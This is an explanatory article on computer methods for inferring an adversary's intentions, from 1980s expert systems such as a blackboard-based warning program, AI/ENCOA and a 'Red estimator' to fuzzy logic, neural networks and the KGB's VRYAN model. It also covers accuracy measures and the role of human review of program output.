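# Predicting enemy intentions by computer: expert systems, fuzzy logic, neural networks and the case for human review

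## What it means to infer an enemy's intentions by computer

Inferring an enemy's intentions by computer means using a program to work out, from reports and sensor data, what an adversary has decided, or is inclined, to do. Armed forces and intelligence services have built such programs since the 1970s. Some try to warn a government that another state is preparing for war. Others assess for a ship's crew whether an approaching aircraft means to attack, or suggest to an army staff where the opposing brigade will go next. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015), which grew out of work for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, calls the field adversarial reasoning and defines it as "computational approaches to inferring and anticipating an enemy's perceptions, intents and actions".

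The programs reach their answers in very different ways, but they share a difficulty because nobody can observe an intention. Sensors detect behaviour, and a person or program must infer the plan behind it. A wrong inference can lead a state to strike without cause, or to do nothing while an enemy prepares an attack. This is why a common recommendation is to have a person review the program's output before anyone acts on it.

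### Capability and intention

An adversary's capability is what it could do with the forces it has, and its intention is what it has decided or is inclined to do. The U.S. Army Intelligence Center's *Methodology and Predictive Analysis* (1995), a handout for student officers, uses the example of an enemy tank battalion that has just moved into the area. Aircraft can spot the tanks, radio patterns can identify the unit, and prisoners can reveal its condition, but the handout says there is no quick and easy method for finding out what the battalion intends to do. That intention matters because a weaker unit with orders to attack within 24 hours is more dangerous than a strong unit that is about to leave. The handout also says intelligence officers tend to stick to "beancounting", because a count of tanks is less likely to embarrass them than a prediction.

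Intention also differs from motive and goal, as Frank Stech argued in a 1980 study described in the Nautilus Institute's *Political and Military Intention Estimation*. A government may want a neighbour's province out of fear or pride, and have the army to take it, but still have no plan to try.

An enemy's intentions are hard to infer largely because they are secret. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (International Security, 2015), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argued that only a state itself knows its intentions. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. A state planning aggression may act peacefully to lull its victim, while a peaceful state may act aggressively to scare off attackers.

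Intentions can also change after an observer has inferred them, because new leaders take over or existing ones change their minds. A count of 300 tanks will still be roughly right next week, but a correct reading of a leader's intentions on Monday can be wrong by Thursday without any visible movement. In air combat, intentions can change in seconds, and some programs allow for this. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) presents one that measures how far new evidence about an aircraft departs from the earlier evidence. When the difference passes a set threshold, the program stops combining the two and starts a new file.

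Rosato concluded that great powers can never be confident of each other's peaceful intentions. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) disputed this in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. One reason to doubt Rosato's claim is that some behaviour reveals more about intentions than other behaviour. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo sets out the reasoning. A friendly or a hostile state could make a gesture that gives up nothing, but a large one-sided cut in weapons reduces what a state can do in a war, and so gives credible evidence about whether it means to fight one. Rosato answers that great powers hardly ever make such cuts because they would be left exposed. But his argument is about plans over the medium to long term, while most warning programs work on a scale of minutes to months. On that scale, an attack needs fuel, ammunition and men in particular places, and a state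 cannot easily hide all of that.

An enemy can stage some of the behavior that a program observes. Kott and Ownby expect any capable adversary to conceal its plans and plant deceptions, and they treat detecting deception as a separate research problem. *OPSEC Indicators*, US military guidance on keeping one's own operations secret, explains that a fixed routine lets an observer anticipate the next step, while varying the routine makes the observations ambiguous. Varying flight paths creates the same ambiguity for a program that uses them to classify aircraft.

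### From report to judgement

Intelligence services use the term "indications and warning" for the work of spotting a coming attack. Pellerin (2012), in the US Defense Department news story *DIA Five-Year Plan Updates Strategic Warning Mission*, describes it as a process for detecting foreign developments that could threaten US interests or citizens, including forewarning of enemy actions or intentions. Its basic unit is the indicator, an observable event that analysts take as a sign of a coming action.

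Kiremidjian, Clarkson and Lenat, in *Expert System for Tactical Indications and Warning (I&W) Analysis*, a design paper from the early 1980s, compared the analyst with a doctor. A doctor summarizes several temperature readings over three days as "fever slowly increasing" and bases the diagnosis on that summary. In the same way, an analyst condenses many reports about particular regiments into one general statement, such as that the enemy has deployed its combat units in successive waves. The analyst then reasons from a small set of these statements and goes back to the raw reports only as a check.

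In an invented case, a brigade has its barracks 60 kilometres from a border. On Tuesday a satellite image shows its vehicle sheds empty. A railway worker says he saw armoured vehicles on flatcars heading east, and radio traffic from the barracks has fallen by half. Each report could have an ordinary explanation, but together they support the indicator that the brigade has left its barracks.

The brigade may have left to attack, to go on exercise, or to relieve another brigade that has spent six months at the border. An analyst who suspects an attack will look for ammunition and field hospitals moving forward. A relief should bring the other brigade home along the same roads within days, and an exercise should end at a training area with most of the live ammunition still in its depots.

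A sign's value as evidence depends on how much more often it occurs under one explanation than under another. Suppose this army moves ammunition forward before nine attacks in ten, but for only one exercise in ten. A report of ammunition moving then favours attack over exercise by nine to one. The departure from barracks happens in every case, so its ratio is one to one and it should not shift the judgement between them. Analysts rarely have such ratios. An enemy who can guess them can also mislead analysts by moving the ammunition last, or by sending empty crates forward during an exercise.

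This chain yields a modest result. James Wirtz, a scholar of intelligence, points out that indications and warning is a method for reporting that an opponent's posture has changed and that dangerous activity has become more likely. Policymakers and the public have come to expect it also to predict who will attack, where and when. In the barracks case, the method can show that an attack is more likely than it was last week, but not that it will happen on Friday.

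### Where a program's knowledge comes from

A program can carry out one step in this chain or all of them. The three main methods differ in where the program gets the knowledge that an analyst would supply from memory.

An expert system draws conclusions by applying if-then rules from human specialists. Kiremidjian and colleagues planned to write their rules from military documents and interviews, then run the program on a case, show the expert its mistakes, and add rules until the mistakes grew rare. In one sample rule, the program activates the indicator "artillery well forward and massed" with high probability if all of a division's own batteries are in place, extra batteries have joined them close behind the front, artillery radio traffic is up, and supplies are building up. That indicator can trigger further rules. Each conclusion comes with a degree of certainty, and a user can trace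 the rules that led to it. The system is limited by what the experts know. None of them had seen a nuclear battlefield, so the planned rules for one would rest on guesses about weapons and tactics.

Fuzzy logic also uses rules, but their conditions can be partly true. If an ordinary rule counts an aircraft as "near" within 50 kilometres, an aircraft at 49 triggers it and one at 51 does not. In fuzzy logic, "the aircraft is near" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. A designer might set the degree to 1 within 20 kilometres and 0 beyond 100, with a straight line between, so an aircraft at 40 kilometres is near to degree 0.75. If the rule also requires the aircraft to point its nose at the ship, and this is true to degree 0.5, a common method takes the smaller number and counts the whole condition as half true. People still supply the knowledge, choosing the curves that set these degrees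 as well as the rules. Bhutia and colleagues' program combines handwritten rules with such degrees and outputs the probabilities that a target is hostile, non-hostile or suspicious.

A neural network consists of numerical weights rather than written rules. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the outputs match the labels, the answers that someone has attached to those examples. In *AeroIntent*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026) used 990 simulated drone flights as examples and labelled each with the objective of the computer script that generated it: transit, reconnaissance, probe (testing a boundary without committing to an attack), strike or escape. Their own network, built on a small model that handles both images and text, scores all five objectives and picks the highest. They caution that the scores rank the candidates and do not measure risk, so a high score for "strike" does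 not show how likely a strike is. The network also does not give an officer a list of reasons to read through, as an expert system can.

### Telling whether a program is right

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a program gets right. The network of Chen and colleagues had an accuracy of 71.56 per cent on flights from scripts that were not used in its training. Recall is the share of actual cases of one kind that a program identifies, and the network's recall was 94 per cent for strikes but 24 per cent for probes. The best of the networks that used only radar tracks had an accuracy of almost 68 per cent, but its recall for probes was 3 per cent. Mistaking a probe for a strike could be dangerous, because the defender may open fire.

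Precision is the share of a program's alarms that are correct. If a program raises forty alarms and attacks follow eight of them, its precision is 20 per cent. If ten attacks took place in all, its recall, the share of attacks it warned of, is 80 per cent. A designer can always raise recall by making the program quicker to sound the alarm, but this usually lowers precision.

A system's precision in use depends on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs. Chen and colleagues tested on equal numbers of flights of each kind. In most real airspace, strikes would be far rarer than innocent transits, so false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms. Wars are rarer still. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint report from an American think tank and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, lists two main obstacles to predicting them. Data on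 such events are scarce and inconsistent, and individual leaders decide impulsively, in ways that even good secret intelligence struggles to anticipate.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a program was built on and the data it is used on. Chen and colleagues deliberately created a mild form of it by keeping whole flight scripts out of training. The test flights still came from the same simulator, with the same three landscapes and the same three types of drone, so a real adversary's drone would differ more from the training data. Expert systems face the problem too. The indicators that Kiremidjian and colleagues listed assume an enemy whose regiments attack with a second wave 3 to 6 kilometres behind the first, so they would work poorly against an army that fights in small scattered groups.

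All of these measures assume that somebody knows the correct answer, which is true in a simulator but often not outside it, even years later. Say the brigade in the invented case goes home after ten days. It may have been on exercise, or its government may have ordered an attack and called it off when the neighbour, alerted by a warning program, mobilised. The program's record will show a false alarm either way, although in the second case the warning was correct and prevented a war. An early warning can also look more accurate than it was, because a government may send troops to the border as a bluff and decide to attack only once they are there. Archives do not always settle such questions. Rosato notes that scholars who have the documents still argue over whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or domination.

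Researchers therefore use substitutes. *Strategic and Robust Task Allocation for Combat Objectives in Adversarial Multi-Agent Environments* (2026) uses records of vehicle battles between human players, which don't state what anyone intended. It bases its labels on what happened next, so a vehicle that steadily closes the distance to a base counts as committed to that base. The paper calls these labels weak. A player who heads for one base as a feint gets the same label as one who means to take it. A program trained on such labels learns to forecast movement, and calling the result "intention" overstates what it has learned. A forecast of movement may be enough for a gunner, who mostly needs to know where the vehicle is going, but not for a government whose own response could change what the enemy does.

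Published results are hard to compare. Bhutia and colleagues surveyed earlier studies of military target intention and found that each used its own simulated battles and its own definitions of the intentions. Their 93 per cent accuracy also comes from data they generated, so comparing it with Chen and colleagues' 71.56 per cent doesn't show which program is better.

### What human review can mean

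Human review means that a person examines a program's inputs, reasoning or conclusion before anyone acts on the conclusion, and can reject it. In practice, the term covers three quite different jobs.

A reviewer who checks the inputs asks whether the reports are true. In the barracks case, the reviewer would ask whether the sheds are empty or merely have new roofs, and whether the railway worker is reliable. Sample data in the design by Kiremidjian and colleagues give imagery a certainty of 80 out of 100, prisoners of war 50 and refugees 30, and a reviewer can dispute such numbers one at a time. Checking inputs catches bad data and planted evidence, but it takes time and is much harder when the input is a stream of radar positions that no one can read by eye.

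Judging the conclusion means accepting the reports and asking whether they add up to an attack. Balakrishnan and colleagues have this in mind when they recommend treating model outputs as "data points for the analyst rather than a source of finished intelligence", to be compared with other evidence. The reviewer needs an independent reason to disagree, such as knowing that the brigade goes on exercise every October. Without one, little prevents automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other available evidence.

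*Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, an essay published by the CIA, separates the intelligence officer's job from the commander's. The officer is the expert on the enemy, and reports what the enemy can do and, where the evidence allows, how probable each course of action is. The commander decides whether to act, and can accept that estimate in full and still hold fire because a mistake would do too much harm or because there is time to wait for another report.

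An organisation can have any one of these without the others. An analyst may check every input but have no say in what follows. A commander may have sole authority to fire but only two minutes to decide, with a screen that reads "hostile" and no access to the data behind it. The commander formally makes the decision, but without some other reason to doubt the screen, the program's output in effect determines it.

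## Rule-based programs for warning and for predicting enemy plans

In the 1980s, while the KGB was running a computer model of a surprise nuclear attack, American contractors and military researchers tried to turn analysts' rules of thumb into expert systems. Lenat, Clarkson and Kiremidjian explained in *An Expert System for Indications & Warning Analysis* (1983) why warning seemed to suit expert systems. Analysts already described their reasoning in informal rules. There were few analysts and they changed jobs often, so a crisis could easily break out where no expert was on hand. They also had to justify each prediction to their superiors, and an expert system can display the chain of rules behind a conclusion.

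### The warning program of 1983

ESL, a Californian defence contractor, developed the program with its own money. It had 60 rules (the paper's conclusion gives 50) and 170 other "frames", which are records with named slots. Each kind of report, indicator and military object had its own frame, and the program created a new one for every incoming report. The frames for objects formed a hierarchy, so a rule about tracked vehicles also applied to a report that mentioned tanks. Other frames recorded how small activities fit into larger ones. Emptying a barracks is part of moving troops, which is part of readying the ground forces, which is part of preparing to attack. These frames also recorded how long each activity takes, so the program could estimate how soon an enemy could reach full readiness.

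The program writes everything it receives or concludes on a shared chart called a blackboard. The horizontal axis shows time in days, and the vertical axis has three levels of abstraction. The bottom level holds specific reports, such as 200 troops assembling at a numbered area. The middle level holds indicators, such as ground forces massing at embarkation points across the country. The top level holds very general statements, such as that the country's forces are at full readiness. Any new entry can trigger rules that add further entries, and the program turns to the next report only when no more rules apply.

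Suppose the report of empty vehicle sheds from the invented case reached this program on a Tuesday. Under one of its rules, a suddenly empty barracks should be followed by the next day by a report that the same troops are travelling by train or road to a nearby assembly point. The program therefore enters a troop movement under Wednesday, tagged as a prediction. Other rules infer earlier events. Troops on a train must have come from somewhere, so a report of rail movement leads the program to enter an emptied barracks a few days earlier, even if no satellite photographed one. Intelligence services miss a good deal, and these filled-in entries can trigger rules that the real reports alone would not.

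The rule for the indicator "ground forces assembling" requires at least six reports, within four days, of troops getting ready to leave their usual bases. At least five must be real reports, so the program cannot activate the indicator mainly on its own predictions. At least four must describe more than 500 troops with an air defence system. A separate indicator of civilian support and preparedness must already be active. If all these conditions are met, the program activates the indicator for at least six days and predicts reports of troops moving in those areas on each of the next four days.

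Departures alone cannot distinguish an attack from an exercise, so the conditions about air defence and civilian preparations probably contribute most to telling them apart. A government has less reason to prepare its civilians for an exercise. These conditions are less useful if exercises often meet them too, and the paper gives no figures for how often that happens.

### Running every rule twice

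Experts rarely know whether the right threshold is six reports or four. Lenat and his co-authors dealt with this by giving each rule a strict and a loose set of conditions and keeping a separate blackboard for each set. If both blackboards lead to the same high-level prediction at about the same time, the prediction does not depend on the exact thresholds, and Lenat's team treats it as more likely to be correct. If only the loose blackboard shows the enemy at full readiness, the program traces the difference back to the rules and conditions that caused it.

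For example, suppose the strict version of the assembly rule needs six reports, the loose version needs only three, and four have come in. Only the loose version would be satisfied. If that difference decided whether the top level showed full readiness, the program would list it as an information gap. The analyst could then ask the people who direct satellites and agents to look at two or three more garrisons. Differences that don't affect the top level can be ignored. In a typical run, the indicators for unusual activity at naval bases and airfields came on in a different order on the two blackboards, but both showed the general state of air and naval readiness.

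The reasoning behind the two blackboards was that if the true conditions lie between the strict and the loose ones, the correct predictions should include everything on the strict blackboard and nothing that is absent from the loose one. Some of the program's rules don't fit this reasoning. For one rule, the experts specified a strict condition of six reports in six days and a loose condition of two reports in a single day. An enemy whose preparations produced exactly one report a day would satisfy the strict condition and fail the loose one. The program also has rules that switch indicators off, and loosening one of those makes it easier for indicators to be switched off on the loose blackboard. Agreement between the blackboards is also weak evidence because both rely on the same experts and would omit any factor those experts forgot.

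Lenat and colleagues tested the program with professional analysts, on reports about two fictitious countries called Upper X and Lower X. They describe it as little more than a prototype, useful for getting analysts' comments on what the next version should do. The paper's only performance figure is for speed. The program handled 30 reports a minute, so a day's few hundred would take about ten minutes. The paper has no count of correct warnings, missed attacks or false alarms. Because the countries were invented, the test could at most have shown whether the program agreed with whoever wrote the scenario.

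### Scoring the enemy's options

*Combining Decision Analysis and Artificial Intelligence Techniques* (Lehner, McIntyre and colleagues, 1985) describes AI/ENCOA, a prototype they built for the U.S. Army. The program scores a short list of actions the enemy might take (ENCOA stands for "enemy courses of action"). Its first model compares a primary attack, a secondary attack, defence and withdrawal by the forces facing one division. If some kind of attack looks likely, a second model compares the routes it could take.

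An earlier aid, ENCOA, used scores without rules. Phelps, Hall and Hoblitzell explained in *Intelligence Aid for Evaluating Enemy Courses of Action (ENCOA)* how to work through it by hand or on a pocket calculator. Analysts had to supply the scores and weights themselves, for instance by rating the strength of an enemy division from 0 to 100. Army staff at Fort Bragg saw practical value in it but suspected that analysts would resist learning the method. AI/ENCOA instead asks questions in the analysts' own terms, such as how many enemy divisions are within 15 kilometres of the front, and uses rules to turn the answers into scores.

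The total for an option is a weighted sum:

score(option) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here each s is the option's score, from 0 to 100, on one factor, and each w is that factor's weight. The factors form a tree, and a factor's overall weight is its own weight multiplied by the weights of the branches above it. In the report's worked example, the analyst answers that the fields of fire, the distances over which weapons have a clear shot, are between 1,500 and 3,000 metres. The rules convert this to 80 for a primary attack, 90 for a secondary attack, 90 for defence and 50 for withdrawal. Fields of fire have a weight of 0.17 among the terrain factors, and terrain has a weight of 0.15 in the whole model, so their overall weight is 0.17 × 0.15 = 0.0255. The answer adds about 2.3 points to the total for defence and 2.0 to the total for a primary attack.

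Once the analyst had answered all eight terrain questions, defence led on terrain with 63.3, followed by a secondary attack with 58.3. The screen showed defence as the best option, with a warning that a secondary attack was nearly as strong and a list of the terrain factors that favoured each. After weighting, the five-point lead is worth only 0.75 points in the final score, so the answers on enemy forces, friendly forces, weather and risk could easily reverse it.

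A score of 63.3 for defence does not mean a 63 per cent chance of it, because the scores are not probabilities. Many of them measure how well an option would suit the enemy, using fixed weights that Lehner and colleagues chose to match the likely outlook of a Soviet commander fighting in Europe. To that extent, the program predicts that the enemy will do what an American expert thinks a Soviet commander ought to do. If Moscow ordered an attack over bad ground for political reasons, the terrain scores would still favour defence. Some other factors, such as the enemy's bridging materials and the movements of its service units, are closer to evidence of an actual plan.

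The report's main finding on performance is that AI/ENCOA could solve certain "textbook" problems and might therefore help to teach students at the Army's intelligence school. Textbook problems come with approved answers, so solving them shows that the program can reproduce what the school teaches. It is little evidence that the program can predict the plans of a real opponent, who may not act as the school teaches.

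### The Red estimator

NATO's air operations centres in the 1980s planned a day ahead, and their staffs had only a few hours to adjust a plan, too little time to get a new assessment of the enemy. The U.S. Air Force hoped that computers could provide one in time. Fletcher (1988), an Air Force captain and master's student, worked on part of this problem in *Structure for a Knowledge-Based System to Estimate Soviet Tactics*. She designed a "Red estimator" that would infer from reports on Soviet units when, where and how they planned to attack.

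The prototype covered six of at least 16 manoeuvres in Soviet doctrine. It first inferred what a Soviet unit was emphasising. It treated heavy radio traffic on the command net as a sign of mobility, because a unit on the move needs orders quickly, and light traffic or decoys as a sign of surprise. It then ranked the places the unit might want to capture, using a list of priorities from Soviet writings and the ratio of forces on the two sides. Another set of rules selected the most likely manoeuvre for taking the top-ranked objective.

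Fletcher reports that the prototype "cannot actually predict Red tactical objectives" or manoeuvres. Most of the reasons she gives concern unfinished software. She used a trial version of a commercial tool for building expert systems, and its errors affected even the storage of rules. The prototype often failed to complete a run. She had no time to build the part that would work out which routes a unit could take, or the rules that would compare its past movements with those a given attack required. The knowledge she put in was too limited to support a real probability for any manoeuvre, and she never checked the confidence levels against Soviet behaviour.

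Her failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a finished program of this kind could have predicted Soviet attacks. Fletcher thought an operational version would be feasible after many years of research. A contractor, E-Systems, also judged the idea workable, because Soviet forces fought rigidly at the tactical level, and proposed a trial in Europe against a Soviet training exercise. That trial would have tested the assumption the whole approach depends on, that the enemy follows its own doctrine.

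DARPA later ran a test against live opponents, although its software relied more on game theory than on rules written by experts. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes simulated street battles in which five experienced players controlled the insurgents without being told whom they faced. A commander fought each battle twice, once with the software's predictions and once with those of a four-person staff. The software side scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs. The paper calls the evidence statistically significant, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in four. The movement forecasts are more persuasive, since the staff's average error in predicting enemy positions was twice the software's. However, both sides could see every unit on the map and the forecasts reached only 30 minutes ahead, whereas a warning analyst has incomplete information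 and must predict further ahead.

### Getting knowledge out of experts

Turning an expert's judgement into rules is slow, a difficulty researchers call the knowledge-acquisition problem. Lehner and colleagues observed that the first set of rules often divides the problem badly, and that a program begins to "look smart" only after several reorganisations. They thought a scoring tree was a better starting point because an expert and a modeller can agree on the factors before anyone writes code.

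A tree still needs numerical weights, and the report's instructions for adding a factor show how loosely these can be based on expert judgment. The weights under each branch must add up to one. To make room for a new factor, "key enemy terrain", with a weight of 0.14, the example cuts the weight of key friendly terrain from 0.29 to 0.15 and, for simplicity, leaves the other weights unchanged. This roughly halves the importance of friendly terrain, although no expert has judged it to be less important.

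Fletcher had no existing practice to copy, because staffs at the time did not attach confidence levels to their predictions or take terrain into account when estimating Soviet actions. Where experts did have methods, they disagreed about which were reliable, so she put rival methods into separate sets of rules and let each contribute to the result. This avoided forcing a consensus and made it harder for an enemy to fool all the methods at once.

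Experts can also assign a probability that no experience supports. One sample rule by Kiremidjian and colleagues gives a 50 per cent probability that an enemy will use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons within 24 hours, or 90 per cent if the enemy has already used them. Its nine conditions include troops digging in, more medical units, soldiers carrying protective equipment and a favourable wind. An army that feared a chemical attack would also dig in and hand out protective equipment, so several of the conditions don't distinguish an enemy planning an attack from one expecting it.

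### When the enemy changes

Rules drawn from an enemy's doctrine need revision when the doctrine changes. Doctrine governs how an army trains and what it buys, so it usually changes slowly, and the people who maintain a program have some time to update it. The harder task is finding every rule a change affects. Fletcher gives the example of a treaty abolishing tactical nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Much Soviet doctrine assumed that troops had to spread out to survive such weapons and move fast to cross contaminated ground. A treaty would therefore require changes to rules about the width of attack routes, the speed of advance and the massing of forces, none of which mention nuclear weapons.

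An enemy can also try to defeat the program by skipping or hiding some preparations. Fletcher's design let users lower the weight of a compromised indicator by editing a text file. But they would first have to notice that the indicator had stopped working, and in peacetime there may be no attack to reveal this.

### Outside the rules

Even an up-to-date rule can fail in a situation its author did not foresee, a weakness that computer scientists call brittleness. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, illustrate it with a medical rule. If a doctor asks whether a patient has a symptom and the patient says yes, the program concludes that the patient has it. The rule fails if the patient lies, misunderstands the question or misremembers. A human doctor allows for these possibilities without being told, whereas a program needs an "unless" condition for each. *Common Sense Reasoning*, on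 the same line of work, gives the example of a program about skin diseases that is useless outside its field.

The rule about empty barracks has the same gap. A flood or a public holiday can empty a barracks, and the program will still predict trains full of troops. That error does little harm, because the trains don't appear. An army that attacks straight from an exercise at the border is more dangerous. Its troops left their barracks weeks earlier, so the assembly rule finds no new departures and the indicator on the blackboard stays off, as it would in peacetime.

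Sharp thresholds cause a smaller kind of brittleness. To show how a user might revise AI/ENCOA, Lehner and colleagues print a sample set of scores for fields of fire:

| Field of fire | Primary attack | Secondary attack | Defend | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3,000 m | 10 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 m | 80 | 85 | 90 | 45 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 m | 90 | 95 | 35 | 55 |
| Under 1,000 m | 100 | 100 | 25 | 65 |

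If an analyst corrects a distance from 3,010 metres to 2,990, a primary attack's score on this factor jumps from 10 to 80. With the weights in the worked example, that moves the total by about 1.8 points. Fuzzy rules remove such jumps, which can change the answer when two options are close.

AI/ENCOA also ranks only the options on its list. If the enemy plans a raid followed by a quick return, the program will still put one of its four options at the top. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd quote the computer scientist John McCarthy's complaint that expert systems "usually do not recognize their own limitations". Fletcher's prototype partly addresses this problem. In one situation where a Soviet unit shows little emphasis on either mobility or surprise, the program reports that it cannot identify Soviet tactics. Her design also flags results with very low confidence, and results with very high confidence,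 since the enemy may have arranged for every sign to agree. These checks are also rules, so they catch only the problems she foresaw.

Lenat tried to remove the cause by giving programs a large store of common sense. Lenat (1995) recalls that he and Mary Shepherd began the Cyc project in 1984, a year after the warning paper, "knowing we had little chance of success". With enough general knowledge about how people talk and remember, a program could work out for itself that a patient might have misheard. A warning program would likewise need to know about floods, public holidays and much else that an analyst never thinks to mention in an interview.

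### Reasoning that a person can check

The main strength of these programs is that a reviewer can follow how they reached a conclusion. In the 1983 program, the analyst points the mouse at any entry on the blackboard to see, in simple English, the rules that put it there. Pointing at one condition of a rule highlights the reports that satisfied it. An analyst who doubts the "ground forces assembling" indicator can check the six reports behind it, and might find that two of them describe the same regiment under different names. That leaves five departures, too few to satisfy the rule. The analyst then has a specific reason to reject the conclusion, which a warning shown without its evidence would not provide.

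Fletcher went further and attached notes and page references to some of her rules. The rule linking radio traffic to mobility cites a page of a Soviet book on tactics, so a reviewer can check whether the passage supports the rule. She considered this openness essential because the enemy would try to deceive the program. The estimator treated every report as true until another contradicted it or the user told it to ignore the report, so the user had to spot planted evidence. The user could ask it to list everything it was relying on.

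Her design also extended the idea behind the strict and loose blackboards. For any objective the user chose, one set of rules identified the unknown facts and calculated how much confidence would change if each took its best or worst value. The user could then decide whether finding out was worth a reconnaissance flight. This part worked separately, but she could not get it to run with the rest of the system.

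Reading the program's reasoning helps a reviewer most when the fault is in a report or rule shown on the screen. It helps much less when a rule is missing, because the chain of reasoning looks complete and the reviewer has to think of what it leaves out. Checking also takes time, and the Air Force wanted the estimator because its staffs were short of time. Neither Lenat and colleagues nor Fletcher measured whether people given these explanations rejected more wrong conclusions than people without them.

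Written rules are also easy for an enemy to read. Fletcher regarded theft as the largest danger to an operational estimator. If Soviet intelligence obtained the rules, Soviet commanders would know how much each sign added to each conclusion and could show NATO the signs that led to the wrong one. They could also avoid triggering the program's checks for deception, and could use the page references that help a reviewer test a rule to see which parts of their own doctrine to depart from.

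## The KGB's computer model of a surprise nuclear attack

From 1979, the KGB, the Soviet Union's intelligence and security service, regularly used a computer model to warn Soviet leaders when the balance of power might tempt the United States into a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB reportedly sent the model's results once a month to the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the country. The American warning programs of the 1980s, by contrast, never got beyond the prototype stage.

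The KGB called the model VRYAN, from the Russian words for "surprise nuclear missile attack". In 1981 it also began a worldwide search for signs that such an attack was coming. Historians usually call the search RYaN, the same acronym without the word for "surprise". KGB cables used both forms, sometimes for the attack itself, and later accounts often treat the model and the search as one. The model compared the total strength of two countries, while the search relied on officers abroad to find and report evidence of plans for an attack.

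### A single number for the balance of power

Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government released it in 2015 with many passages blacked out. According to the board, the KGB told the Politburo in the late 1970s that it could no longer assess the balance between the Soviet Union and the United States without a computer model. The model it built had a database of 40,000 weighted elements. A special KGB unit of about 200 people entered fresh data, and the State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

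The model fixed the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union on the same scale. The KGB's specialists believed their country was safe from an American first strike at 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. They considered it dangerously inferior below 40, when the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45.

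No country had ever launched a nuclear first strike against another nuclear power, so the specialists had no cases to check these thresholds against. The board's account doesn't explain why danger began at 40 rather than 30 or 50.

The score measured capability, and the KGB inferred intention from it by assuming that the United States might be inclined to attack once it had decisive superiority. The historical evidence for this was poor. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, and it did not use them on the Soviet Union, although it had few of them at the time. Yuri Andropov, the KGB chairman who became Soviet leader in late 1982, gave a different account of American motives in July 1981. In a conversation quoted by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of essays on East German intelligence files, he said that the Americans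 wanted superiority so that they could declare "checkmate" without starting a war. He added that he might be wrong. If he was right, a falling score should have led the KGB to expect political pressure from Washington rather than a nuclear attack.

### Assumptions built into the weights

The model's elements reportedly came from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists considered decisive in the Second World War. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA, found that memories of Germany's catastrophic surprise attack in 1941 shaped Soviet fears of an American strike. But the Soviet Union fought Germany for almost four years, long enough for labour, raw materials and factory output to affect the result. An American missile would have arrived in about half an hour. The number of Soviet warheads that survived to hit back would then have mattered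 a great deal, and currency reserves would not have mattered.

The board cited American simulations that tried to approximate VRYAN, in which the Soviet Union could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed to meet its wartime objectives after a surprise attack. The board took this as a sign of how vulnerable the Soviet Union would have looked. But a quarter of 6,100 is about 1,500, and an American president who expected that many nuclear explosions in return would have had a very strong reason not to attack. A score for overall power can fall steadily without weakening that reason.

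The score was also close enough to the danger line for a modest error to matter. If the specialists had given every Soviet factor 12 per cent less weight, the score would have been 45 × 0.88 = 39.6, below the line, although nothing in either country had changed. If the weights already in use were 12 per cent too low, the correct score would have been 45 ÷ 0.88, or about 51, well above the line.

The weights also settled how much each kind of strength counted. In an invented version with only two factors, the United States scores 100 on both, while the Soviet Union scores 75 for military strength and 25 for its economy. The same facts can then lead to any of the KGB's verdicts:

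| Weight on military strength | Weight on economy | Soviet score | Verdict on the KGB's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 40 | On the danger line |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 45 | The 1984 reading |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 60 | Safe |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 70 | Safe with a margin |

Using 40,000 elements does not remove this problem. If the elements counted equally and each had an unrelated error of 12 per cent, averaging them would divide the error by the square root of 40,000, which is 200, leaving about 0.06 per cent. But averaging does not reduce an error that the elements share, such as a general tendency to overrate industry. Choosing the factors from one earlier war is a likely source of shared error.

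The board suspected that the model nevertheless appealed to Soviet leaders, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers. It seemed scientific, and it reduced a confusing situation to a number.

### The catalogue of warning signs

Andropov announced the search for warning signs to KGB officers in secret speeches in March and May 1981. He told the foreign intelligence service that its main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), an American research group, published the texts of the speeches from the KGB archive in Ukraine. The planners had until November 1981 to send out their first requirements, and some field officers thought the rush produced bad ones.

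A directive of February 1983 gave KGB stations in NATO countries seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to find out where Western leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held, and what the heads of churches and banks were doing. They had to report every two weeks, even when they had found nothing new. The KGB estimated that an attack would come 7 to 10 days after NATO's preliminary decision to launch it. Both the decision and the attack could therefore fall between two routine reports, so only an urgent telegram would have given useful warning.

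The KGB drew its allies into the work, including the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. According to the Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986), the catalogue by then had 292 indicators on political leadership, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. The Stasi reported that it covered 226 of them, or 77 per cent, "to varying degree". This percentage counts all indicators equally. The Stasi admitted that its coverage of political and military leaders needed more work, and that it had no reliable way of monitoring American strategic nuclear forces, which would have carried out the attack.

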